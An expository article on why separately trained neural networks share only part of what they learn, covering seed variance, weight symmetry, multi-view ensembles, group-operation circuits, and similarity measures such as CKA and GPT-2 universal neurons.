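# Why separately trained neural networks share only part of what they learn

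## What it means for two networks to share what they have learned

Artificial neural networks learn a task from examples, and what they learn depends partly on chance. Researchers who train the same network twice on the same data usually get two networks of about equal accuracy whose inner workings match only in part. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. All four had the same architecture (arrangement of computing units) and training photographs, and differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracies on a separate validation set were 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent. These accuracies do not show whether any two of the networks classify the same photographs correctly, rely on the same parts of a photograph, or have formed the same internal detectors.

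### Runs, layers and features

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program feeds in labelled examples in small batches, measures the error after each batch, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This whole process is called a training run. The starting weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random, and the examples themselves are often randomly altered, for instance by flipping an image. The computer makes these choices with a random number generator, whose output is determined by a number called the seed. If two runs differ only in their seed, any difference between the trained networks is therefore due to chance.

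The function consists of layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks, writes this as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where L is the number of layers. Each neuron in a layer produces one number for each input, called its activation. Recording the activations of a layer's D neurons on N inputs gives a table with N rows and D columns, which is the layer's representation. Each row is the layer's encoding of one input, and each column contains one neuron's activations for all the inputs.

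A feature is a neuron or a combination of neurons that responds to a property of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle or a human face. The combination is a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations, called a direction. Some properties show up only in a direction because training does not require a network to give each property its own neuron.

A decision pattern is a combination of input parts that measurably changes the network's output, whereas a feature lies inside the network. Researchers find decision patterns by masking parts of the input and recording how the output changes. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which studies deep neural networks (networks with many layers), gives the example "It is raining cats and dogs!" The last four words together push a language network's output towards the meaning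 "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes the effect.

### Three levels at which networks can match

Two networks can match in their internal features, their decision patterns, or their answers. A match at one of these levels is only weak evidence of a match at the others, as the three small networks below show. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, passes them through two hidden neurons, and combines the results into one output.

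| Network | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | How the output combines them | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | x₂ | neuron 1 + neuron 2 | x₁ + x₂ |
| B | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | neuron 1 alone | x₁ + x₂ |
| C | x₁ | x₂ | neuron 1 − neuron 2 | x₁ − x₂ |

Networks A and B give the same answer to every possible input, including every masked input, so no masking experiment could reveal a difference in their decision patterns. Yet no neuron in A computes what any neuron in B computes. Networks A and C have identical hidden layers but give different answers.

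Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved the general version for two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x, the input x multiplied by one table of weights and then by another. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden layer but not the output, because Q and its inverse cancel. (Network B is network A transformed by the Q whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1).) Braun and colleagues could therefore pick a solution to their example task in which the hidden representations of the items traced the shape of an elephant. Networks whose output must withstand random disturbance of the weights have less freedom, because they have to use representations that reflect the structure of the task. The proof therefore shows what is possible in two-layer linear networks, but not how much networks from real training runs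 differ.

The levels agree more closely under another definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similarity between representations as similarity on one task, reconstructing the whole input. Two representations that match in this sense also match on every task derived from the input, although the reverse does not hold. Networks A and C are not a counterexample, because their hidden layers contain the same information and a new output layer could make either one compute the sum. The definition concerns what a later layer could recover from a representation, while the table above also records what each network does with it.

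Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks answer differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. A and C are an example of this exception.

Two networks can also give the same answers but have different decision patterns. Suppose that two classifiers both label the review "The plot was dull and predictable" as negative, one because of "dull" and the other because of "predictable". Their answers agree until someone masks one of the two words. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) looked for this in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned 200 copies of an existing language model, which means they trained it further on labelled texts, and varied only the seed. They then kept the copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and the texts to which all of those copies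 gave the same label. For each copy, they scored how much each word contributed to the decision and correlated those scores with the average scores of the other copies.

How closely the scores agreed depended on the task. When a single first name determined the label, "John" for one class and "James" for the other, the scores were almost identical across 100 copies. When the experimenters replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7; random scores would have given about zero. Scores also agreed less on telling news articles from opinion pieces than on telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts. An older comparison, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), found that on average 40 to 60 percent of the most important units differ from seed to seed. Both studies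 score units such as words one at a time, so they are a rough guide to decision patterns that combine several words.

Two networks can be equally accurate without giving the same answers, because they can classify different images correctly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, ran one training procedure 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and changed only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but 36.2 percent of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared pairs of small classifiers of handwritten digits. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks were within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy but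 disagreed on about 3.1 percent of their predictions. The networks in each pair shared their starting weights and differed in the order in which they learned two earlier tasks, so this figure does not measure the effect of the seed.

Networks with similar accuracy can differ much more in other behaviour. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change to the input will change the network's answer. Across ten random seeds, that share varied by as much as 83 percentage points. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where accuracy varied by half a percentage point across 50 seeds.

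### Rules, thresholds and the choice of networks

Whether networks A and B share what they have learned depends on the rule for what counts as a match. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and by the same amount, every neuron in A has a correlation of about 0.71, in absolute value, with every neuron in B. A researcher who pairs neurons one to one and accepts correlations above 0.7 will report that the networks share everything, but raising the cut-off to 0.75 leaves no matches. A researcher whose rule allows rotation, reflection and rescaling of the whole layer will find a perfect match.

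No single rule about which differences between representations to ignore is right for every purpose. Most measures ignore the order of the neurons, since their numbering is arbitrary, and many also ignore rotations. Some ignore any invertible linear transformation. Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs in the comparison, these measures treat all full-rank representations as equivalent, whatever the networks have learned.

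Published conclusions vary with the rule used to match neurons. Li and colleagues paired each neuron with its most strongly correlated counterpart in another network and found near-perfect matches for some neurons and poor ones for others. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for small groups of neurons that match between two networks within a set tolerance, and concluded that almost no single neuron or small group learns a similar representation in both. Because the two works used different rules, their conclusions do not directly conflict.

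Whether two networks count as sharing what they have learned can depend on the threshold, even when the rule for comparing them stays fixed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured the smallest set of components that carries the information a network needs for its answer. They replaced the activations of a candidate set with activations from a different input and checked how often the output changed to match that input. With a required success rate of 90 percent, the smallest sufficient set had two attention heads (components that pass information between words) in all five language models tested, which differed only in their seed. At 95 percent, some models needed two heads and others three. In 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one,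 though all 30 solved their task with perfect accuracy. Two networks with sets of the same size may still differ in what their components do.

The third choice is which networks to compare. Chen and colleagues count a decision pattern as shared only if its effect exceeds a threshold in every network under comparison. If each network's list of patterns stays fixed, adding a network can shorten the shared list but never lengthen it. Their experiments compare pairs of networks that differ by more than chance, such as a smaller and a larger version of the language model BERT, or two image classifiers of different design. A pattern may therefore be missing from one network because of that network's size or architecture. "Shared component" thus means a feature or decision pattern that a stated rule finds in every network compared, and "model-specific component" means one that the rule finds in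 a single network and does not match in any other.

### The claim that the unshared part is overfitted

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation for why networks trained for the same task share only part of their decision patterns. Each network may learn common knowledge that the others also learn, while overfitting some out-of-distribution patterns. Overfitting means learning patterns that fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. Chen and colleagues also believe that shared patterns are more faithful, which roughly means that they give a truer account of what the network has learned.

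The paper defines the generalization power of a network's patterns as the fraction of its strongest patterns that the other networks share. In machine learning, "generalization" usually means success on new examples, but a high score here does not show that the patterns hold for new data.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) usually describes an input unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Klabunde and colleagues use it in this sense when they warn that networks that agree on easy test inputs may disagree on OOD ones. Chen and colleagues apply the term to individual decision patterns and say that unshared patterns "can be regarded as OOD information", so even an ordinary sentence can contain OOD material. In one of their examples, two networks share a pattern that joins "black" and "dog", but only one has a pattern that joins "they" and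 "said".

Under the new usage, a pattern counts as out-of-distribution if other networks lack it, so unshared patterns are out-of-distribution by definition. The claim that they are also overfitted could still be false, because overfitting keeps its ordinary meaning.

There are at least three competing explanations. One is that training data often contain several good clues to the same answer, so two networks may learn different features that both work on new examples. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) supports part of this explanation. It concludes that networks trained with different seeds learn different features, and that the difference comes from the networks rather than from the methods used to explain them. However, the different features may not be equally good.

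Networks may also hold the same information in different coordinates, as A and B do. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a single affine layer (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) can often connect part of one trained image network to part of another without significant loss of performance, even though the two started from different weights.

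The last rival explanation is measurement error. Chen and colleagues found evidence for it when they applied an earlier extraction method twice to one BERT model and one sentence, changing only the extraction's starting values. They kept the 100 strongest patterns of each type from each run, and the two sets overlapped by 21 percent. The model's weights were the same both times, so the mismatch came entirely from the extraction.

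## Why training on one task ends in different networks

Even a perfect method of comparison would find differences between two separately trained networks. Some are only differences in how the neurons are numbered, but others are real, because several solutions usually fit the training data equally well. The starting weights, the order of the data and earlier training determine which solution a run reaches.

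### Reordering the hidden neurons

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) explains that this works because the activation function, the fixed rule that turns a neuron's weighted input into its activation, acts on each neuron separately. A layer of 128 neurons has 128! possible orders, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵, and all of them give the same outputs.

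Comparing two networks weight by weight can therefore be misleading. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons that use ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are also 1 and −1, the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still x. Averaging the two networks' weights position by position makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

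Researchers test whether two trained networks are equivalent by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring the error along the way. If the error stays low, the networks are "linearly mode connected". *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* describes a 2022 conjecture that all networks from ordinary training runs could be linearly connected once their neurons are in matching order. Several research groups have since found reorderings that connect separately trained networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a weaker result for linear networks with invertible weights: after a suitable reordering, any two zero-error solutions can be connected by a path along which the error stays zero, though the path may bend.

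Low error along a straight line between two networks' weights does not prove that the networks have the same features. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that very wide networks, those with many neurons per layer, tend to have low error along this line even without any reordering of their neurons. The proposed explanation is that the two sets of weights hardly interfere with each other, so the merged network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. Two wide networks could therefore have low error along the line even if their features were quite different.

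The weights of two networks look unrelated because their neurons are in different orders. Most measures for comparing networks already ignore this order, so reordering cannot explain why some features remain unmatched under them.

### Several solutions fit the same data

If two solutions both classify every training example correctly, the data give little reason to prefer one over the other. This is common because modern image classifiers often reach about 100 percent accuracy on their training photographs.

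*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) builds a theory on this observation. The paper calls data "multi-view" when a class has several features, any one of which is usually enough to recognise it. A car, for instance, is recognisable by its headlights, wheels or windows. The theory predicts that each run learns only some of these views, and that which ones it learns is random.

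Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs of cars, of which 800 show both headlights and wheels, 100 show only headlights, and 100 show only wheels. In one run, the network happens to learn to detect headlights first, which is enough to classify 900 of the photographs. Once it classifies a photograph correctly by a wide margin, that photograph has almost no further effect on the weights. The 100 photographs that show only wheels are too few for the network to learn a wheel detector, so it memorises them using accidental details such as noise. It ends up with 100 percent accuracy on the training photographs and about 90 percent on new ones with the same mix. A second run that learns to detect wheels first reaches the same accuracies.

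| New car photographs | Share | Network that learned headlights | Network that learned wheels | Average of both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights and wheels | 80% | correct | correct | correct |
| Headlights only | 10% | correct | wrong | correct |
| Wheels only | 10% | wrong | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The average is right because a network that has learned a view gives a stronger signal than a network that hasn't. In Allen-Zhu and Li's version of the example, each photograph also contains a trace of the other class at a tenth of the normal strength, such as a shape on a car that slightly resembles a cat's ear. Given a photograph that shows only wheels, the headlight network scores 0 for "car" and perhaps 0.1 for "cat", so it classifies the photograph as "cat". The wheel network scores 1 for "car", so the average is 0.5 for "car" and at most 0.1 for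 "cat".

Two runs may also learn the same view, and then averaging them gains nothing. If each run is equally likely to learn either view, two runs differ half the time, and a pair's expected accuracy is 95 percent. With ten runs, the chance that all of them miss the same view is 1 in 512. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this result for a two-layer convolutional network (a type of image classifier) trained on artificial data with many classes. If a share μ of the examples shows only one view, a single network's error is very probably between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while the error of a large enough ensemble is at most 0.01μ.

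The example bears on the claim by Chen and colleagues that unshared patterns are overfitted. One network lacks the headlight detector and the other lacks the wheel detector, so a rule that requires a match in both networks would class each detector as model-specific. Yet each detector works on 90 percent of new car photographs, so neither is overfitted in the ordinary sense. The details that each network memorised about its last 100 training photographs are overfitted, but they are also model-specific, so comparing the two networks would not separate them from the valid features.

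### Evidence that real photographs have several views

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the image classifier WideResNet-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and varied only the random seed. The mean test accuracy was 81.51 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Averaging the ten networks' outputs raised accuracy to 84.69 percent. The networks were almost equally accurate but made different errors.

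More neurons alone do not explain the gain. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of four networks, the most that memory allowed, as one large network, its accuracy was 81.83 percent, barely above that of a single network. They also trained one new network of the original size to reproduce the ensemble's graded outputs, such as "80 percent cat, 10 percent dog", a technique called knowledge distillation. That network reached 83.81 percent. A single network can therefore hold most of what the ensemble learned, even though ordinary training does not put it there. According to a Microsoft Research article on the work, ordinary training misses some views because, once the network classifies most photographs correctly using the first views it learns, too few photographs are left for it to learn the others.

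Averaging could also help if each network overfitted different accidental patterns, because the resulting errors would partly cancel. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the broader idea that ensembles merely cancel random variation. They drew artificial inputs from bell-shaped distributions, which have no multi-view structure. Accuracy varied more between runs on these data than on CIFAR-100, but averaging did not generally improve it. This is evidence against cancellation as a universal explanation, although networks may overfit photographs differently from random numbers.

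In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested more directly whether photographs contain several features that are each enough to classify them. They used an intermediate layer of a trained network as the input for new networks, then removed seven-eighths of that layer's channels (groups of neurons that each look for one feature across the whole image). For a WideResNet-28-10, the accuracy of single networks fell only from 81.23 to 80.12 percent, and that of the ensemble from 84.05 to 83.51 percent. An eighth of the channels was therefore enough to classify the photographs almost as accurately. The experiment supports the claim about the data but does not identify which views ordinary training runs miss. For that, Allen-Zhu and Li offer heat maps in which ten separately trained networks rely on different parts of the same car photographs. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) calls the multi-view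 account a hypothesis and a possible explanation, which fairly describes its standing for real photographs.

### Group operations: a recurring algorithm with varying parts

For some mathematical tasks, unlike recognising a car, researchers can list all the possible features in advance and check which ones each run learned. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda did this with groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A group is a set of reversible operations in which performing one operation after another always gives an operation in the same set. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which mathematicians call S₅. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to name the single rearrangement with the same combined effect.

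Their proposed algorithm uses group representations. This is a different meaning of "representation" from a layer's activations: a group representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined operation.
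3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

Addition on a 12-hour clock shows why several group representations can solve one task. Here each matrix is a rotation, and the score for an answer c is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12), where the whole number k, called the frequency, identifies the group representation. For 5 + 9, the right answer is 2, and it gets the top score of 2 whether k is 1 or 5. But the wrong answer 3 gets about 1.73 when k is 1 and −1.73 when k is 5, where the highest-scoring wrong answers are 7 and 9. A network that uses k = 1 and another that uses k = 5 would always give the same answer, although their features differ.

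Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ with different seeds. Irreducible group representations are the basic ones from which all others are built, and S₅ has six besides the trivial one. Most networks learned two of the six, usually "sign" (which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps) and the four-dimensional "standard" one. Others learned different ones or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Across seven groups and two architectures, the researchers found the same general algorithm. They concluded that networks share a family of solutions ("weak universality") but do not all learn the same features, as "strong universality" would require.

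Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup but disagreed about which algorithm the networks learn. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In their account, each neuron sorts the rearrangements into a few blocks, called cosets. For example, every rearrangement in one block might move the first object to the fifth place. Neurons become active when the combined rearrangement is not in a particular block, and together many neurons rule out every answer but one. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on the rearrangements of six objects, over 99.2 percent of neurons showed some sorting of this kind.

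The coset account also fits an experimental result that the matrix account does not predict. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its input is negative or zero, but in the coset account only an input of zero means that the answer is in the block. Stander and colleagues removed this ambiguity by replacing ReLU with the absolute value. The networks' average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ without any retraining.

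Stander and colleagues also found neurons that sorted by the same type of block but corresponded to different group representations in different runs. Under Chughtai and colleagues' method, these would count as different circuits (groups of neurons that do one job together), even though they behave identically. Some of the reported variation between runs may therefore come from how researchers describe the circuits.

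Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They observed that the group representation in each neuron acts by rearranging a small fixed set of vectors, which explains why the neuron also sorts by cosets. To test this explanation, they turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a trained network faster than checking every input would. The program guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of their 100 networks. A similar program based on cosets alone gave no accuracy guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, so the algorithm is not fully settled even for this small task.

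Their account does explain why networks learn some group representations more often than others. This had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, because the standard representation and a close relative both have four dimensions, yet networks learned the standard one much more often. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for its relative. Networks trained from different seeds still learn different representations, but the smaller the minimum set of vectors a representation needs, the more often networks learn it.

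McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks which earlier researchers had credited with different algorithms for clock-style addition all follow one abstract procedure. Each network uses a few frequencies to narrow down the answer, and relabelling the numbers makes neurons with different frequencies look alike. On the 12-hour clock, for example, multiplying every number by 5 turns the pattern for frequency 1 into the pattern for frequency 5. Two networks can therefore follow the same procedure but have no frequencies in common. None of these later papers shows that every seed leads to the same group representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how to calculate the probability of each outcome from the network's width and the strength of weight decay, a training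 rule that shrinks the weights.

### How the starting weights decide

In simplified networks, mathematicians can trace which solution a network learns back to its starting weights. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network that sees every possible pair of inputs during training. They proved that, from almost any random start, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible group representation (together with its mirror image, the complex conjugate). A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every representation. For groups in which the order of the operations does not matter, such as clock addition, they also proved that the initially dominant representation grows while the others shrink exponentially.

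*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) contains a similar result for clock-style addition. Under its assumptions about the random starting weights, the frequencies in a neuron keep the same ranking throughout training, so the starting weights are enough to predict which frequency will dominate. Both proofs leave out much of ordinary training, including the random order of the examples.

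Networks with different starting weights can still develop visibly similar structure. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of a small language model with about three million weights, each with its own starting weights and data order. They measured how each attention head affected the prediction of particular pieces of text, and drew the results for each model as a two-dimensional map. Similar kinds of text, such as numbers or the ends of words, tended to appear in the same parts of all four maps, and the maps developed in similar ways during training. The comparison covers only the broad organisation of four small models, so individual features may still differ.

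### How training history leaves a trace

Two networks can also differ because of what they learned earlier. Mutlu tested this with pairs of networks that started from the same weights and learned to classify digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with ten passes through the data for each group, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced mixture of all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. If this shared training erased the effects of the earlier order, the two networks should have become alike internally.

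In 16 pairs, the two networks matched in accuracy within 10,000 weight updates, both at 97 percent or higher. Mutlu compared them internally using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers respond to a set of inputs and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The "history score" is 1 minus the average alignment at two layers, so zero would mean no remaining difference by this measure. The matched pairs had a mean score of 0.139 (95 percent confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153), and their answers differed on about 3.1 percent of the test images.

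Longer training did not remove the difference. In a separate experiment with five pairs, Mutlu extended the common phase to 50,000 updates. The mean history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. By then, the average accuracy gap was only 0.18 points. The rise may be due to chance, as Mutlu acknowledges, but the score showed no sign of falling towards zero.

He then checked whether one network in each pair had lost information about the digits. He froze all 20 pairs after 10,000 updates and trained a linear probe, which is a new linear classifier, on the activations of one layer in each network. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the probes' accuracy differed between the two histories by an average of 0.09 points, and a statistical test supported equivalence within half a point. With 50 examples per digit, the difference was 0.58 points. The layer therefore contained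 nearly the same information about the digits under both histories, but a new classifier needed slightly more examples to use it under one history than under the other.

Two further experiments examined the cause, each with five pairs. In the first, both stages of early training included all ten digits, upright in one stage and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with a mean history score of 0.162, so the effect does not depend on learning different digits at different times. The second experiment tested the role of ReLU. A ReLU neuron does not adjust its incoming weights for any example that gives it a negative input, which could preserve old features. Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which passes a small signal when a neuron's input is negative. After 50,000 updates, the mean score was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. The score was lower with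 LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant in conventional tests.

The experiment has a single author and covers only one small architecture and one easy dataset. Mutlu also gives no history score for pairs that learned the tasks in the same order and differed only slightly, such as in the sequence of examples in the final phase. Small differences between two runs can grow during training, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from task order. The result does show that two networks can still differ after 50,000 identical updates.

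### Whether larger networks differ less

The effect of size depends on which part of the network grows. Adding neurons to a layer should, in some cases, make networks more alike. In He, Wang and colleagues' analysis of clock-style groups, every group representation is equally likely to win in each neuron. If there were ten representations and the outcome in each neuron were independent, a given representation would be missing from about 12 percent of networks with 20 neurons, but only about 1 in 38,000 networks with 100 neurons. Individual neurons would still vary from run to run, but wide networks would almost always contain all ten representations.

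More layers can have the opposite effect. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn every available frequency for clock-style addition. Networks with another layer, or with learned input codes, used far fewer, and the number grew only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. An earlier study of addition on a clock with 113 numbers found networks that used between three and eight of the 56 available frequencies. If two networks each used five of the 56 at random, they would share fewer than one on average. Chughtai and colleagues also found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learned fewer group representations than simpler networks with fewer weights. Because the architecture changed along with the size, that comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

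For photographs, the evidence is indirect. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, combining ten 28-layer networks into an ensemble improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.75 points at twice the standard width and by 3.18 points at ten times the standard width. The smaller gain could mean that each wider network learns more of the available views, but the wider networks also made fewer errors individually. The ensemble removed a similar share of errors at both widths, about 20 percent for the narrower networks and 17 percent for the wider ones. Depth made almost no difference to the gain at the larger width, where networks with 16, 22 and 28 layers all improved by between 3.15 and 3.18 points.

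## How much of the internal representation is shared

Estimates of how much two separately trained networks share internally range from nearly everything to almost nothing, and much of this variation comes from how strictly the networks are matched. A loose rule compares whole layers and allows any rotation to align them. A stricter rule requires groups of neurons to carry the same information, and the strictest requires each neuron to have its own counterpart in the other network.

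### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure behind Mutlu's history score, gives a single number for two layers. For the linear version, researchers record both layers' activations on the same N inputs and subtract each neuron's average, so that every column of the two tables, X and Y, has a mean of zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a neuron in one layer varies together with a neuron in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these values over all pairs of neurons, and the denominator rescales the total so that CKA lies between 0 and 1.

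XXᵀ is an N × N table of the similarities between every pair of inputs, as the layer encodes them. CKA also equals the cosine similarity between the two layers' tables, so it is high when both layers treat the same pairs of inputs as alike.

CKA does not depend on the order of a layer's neurons, their average activations, the layer's overall scale, or any rotation or reflection of the layer. It is therefore exactly 1 for the hidden layers of networks A and B in the earlier example.

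CKA also gives the most weight to the signals that vary most. Suppose two layers have two neurons each, and one neuron in each layer computes the same signal, with three times the standard deviation of the other neurons. The remaining two neurons are unrelated to each other and to the shared signal. Half of each layer then has no match, but CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If all the signals were equally strong, CKA would be 0.5.

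High similarity scores can also have causes other than shared learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent finding that a network's width and depth can inflate similarity measures. According to that finding, networks mainly share local structure, meaning which inputs lie close to one another.

Even whole-layer comparisons have found differences between seeds. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and compared how each layer arranged the same images. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but their middle and later layers differed substantially. The position of each category's centre relative to the others was mostly the same across networks, but the arrangement of individual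 images around it varied.

### Matching groups of neurons

Besides pairing single neurons across their four image classifiers, Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from a small group of neurons in another network, and they sorted the neurons of both networks into matching clusters. They concluded that separately trained networks share some core features but not some rarer ones. The networks also tended to span the same low-dimensional spaces of activations but to divide those spaces differently among their neurons.

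*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* replaced these separate techniques with one precise rule. A group of neurons in one network matches a group in another if weighted sums of each group's neurons can reproduce every neuron in the other group, to within a relative error ε. Weighted sums are the natural standard because they are all that the next layer receives. If two groups match exactly, the next layer could draw the same signals from either one.

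The union of two matches is again a match, so every pair of layers has one largest match that contains all the others. To find it, an algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly deletes any neuron that the remaining neurons of the other layer cannot reproduce, until there are none left to delete. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

The table below shows the results of applying three rules to the same small layers. The signals s, t and u are uncorrelated and equally strong, and 3s is s at three times its strength.

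| One network's neurons | The other network's neurons | CKA | Share of neurons in the largest match | Highest correlation between two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | s + t and s − t | 1.00 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 3s and t | 3s and u | 0.99 | 50% | 1.00 |
| s and t | s + t and u | 0.63 | 0% | 0.71 |

The bottom row shows how severe the group rule can be. The neuron s + t is the sum of the other network's two neurons, so the layers clearly have something in common. But s + t and u don't determine s or t alone, so the algorithm deletes both. That leaves nothing from which to reproduce s + t, and the score falls to zero.

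*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* applied the rule to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each experiment compared five networks with different starting weights. In most convolutional layers the largest match contained very few neurons, and in the deeper networks it contained almost none.

Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored much higher. According to the paper, the early layers have little room to vary because they process the same images with few weights, and the last layers have to agree because accurate networks give mostly the same answers. Consistent with this, the layers near the output did not match in an ImageNet experiment where the networks were less accurate. When a layer had a large overall match, that match rarely broke down into smaller ones.

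The paper ends with the question of whether the networks learn different representations or the rule is a poor measure of similarity. The rule probably accounts for much of the result. It counts all neurons equally, whether they barely vary or dominate the layer, and one failed reconstruction can cause others, as in the bottom row of the table. The earlier finding that a single affine layer can often join one trained network to part of another would also be hard to explain if their representations had almost nothing in common.

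### Neurons that recur across five language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched single neurons across copies of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). They used five copies each of the small and medium models, and copies of the same size differed only in their random seed. They chose this difference because it is the smallest possible, so larger ones should leave the networks with even less in common.

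The comparison covers the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, but not the attention heads. It has four steps:

1. Record the activations of every neuron in all five models on the same 100 million tokens of text.
2. For each neuron in one model, find the neuron in another model whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Do this for each of the other four models and average the four correlations.
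3. Repeat the search with a randomly rotated version of each layer in the other models, and average again.
4. Subtract the average in step 3 from the average in step 2. Gurnee and colleagues call the result the excess correlation, and call a neuron universal if it exceeds 0.5.

The rotation provides a baseline, which is needed because GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons, and the best match among so many can look good even for a neuron with no real counterpart. A rotated layer contains almost the same information as the original, but each of its "neurons" is a random mixture of the real ones. If a neuron correlates as well with a random mixture as with any real neuron, the match reflects the layer's overall content and is not evidence of an individual counterpart. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.60 and is universal,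 while one with 0.70 and 0.30 has an excess of 0.40 and is not.

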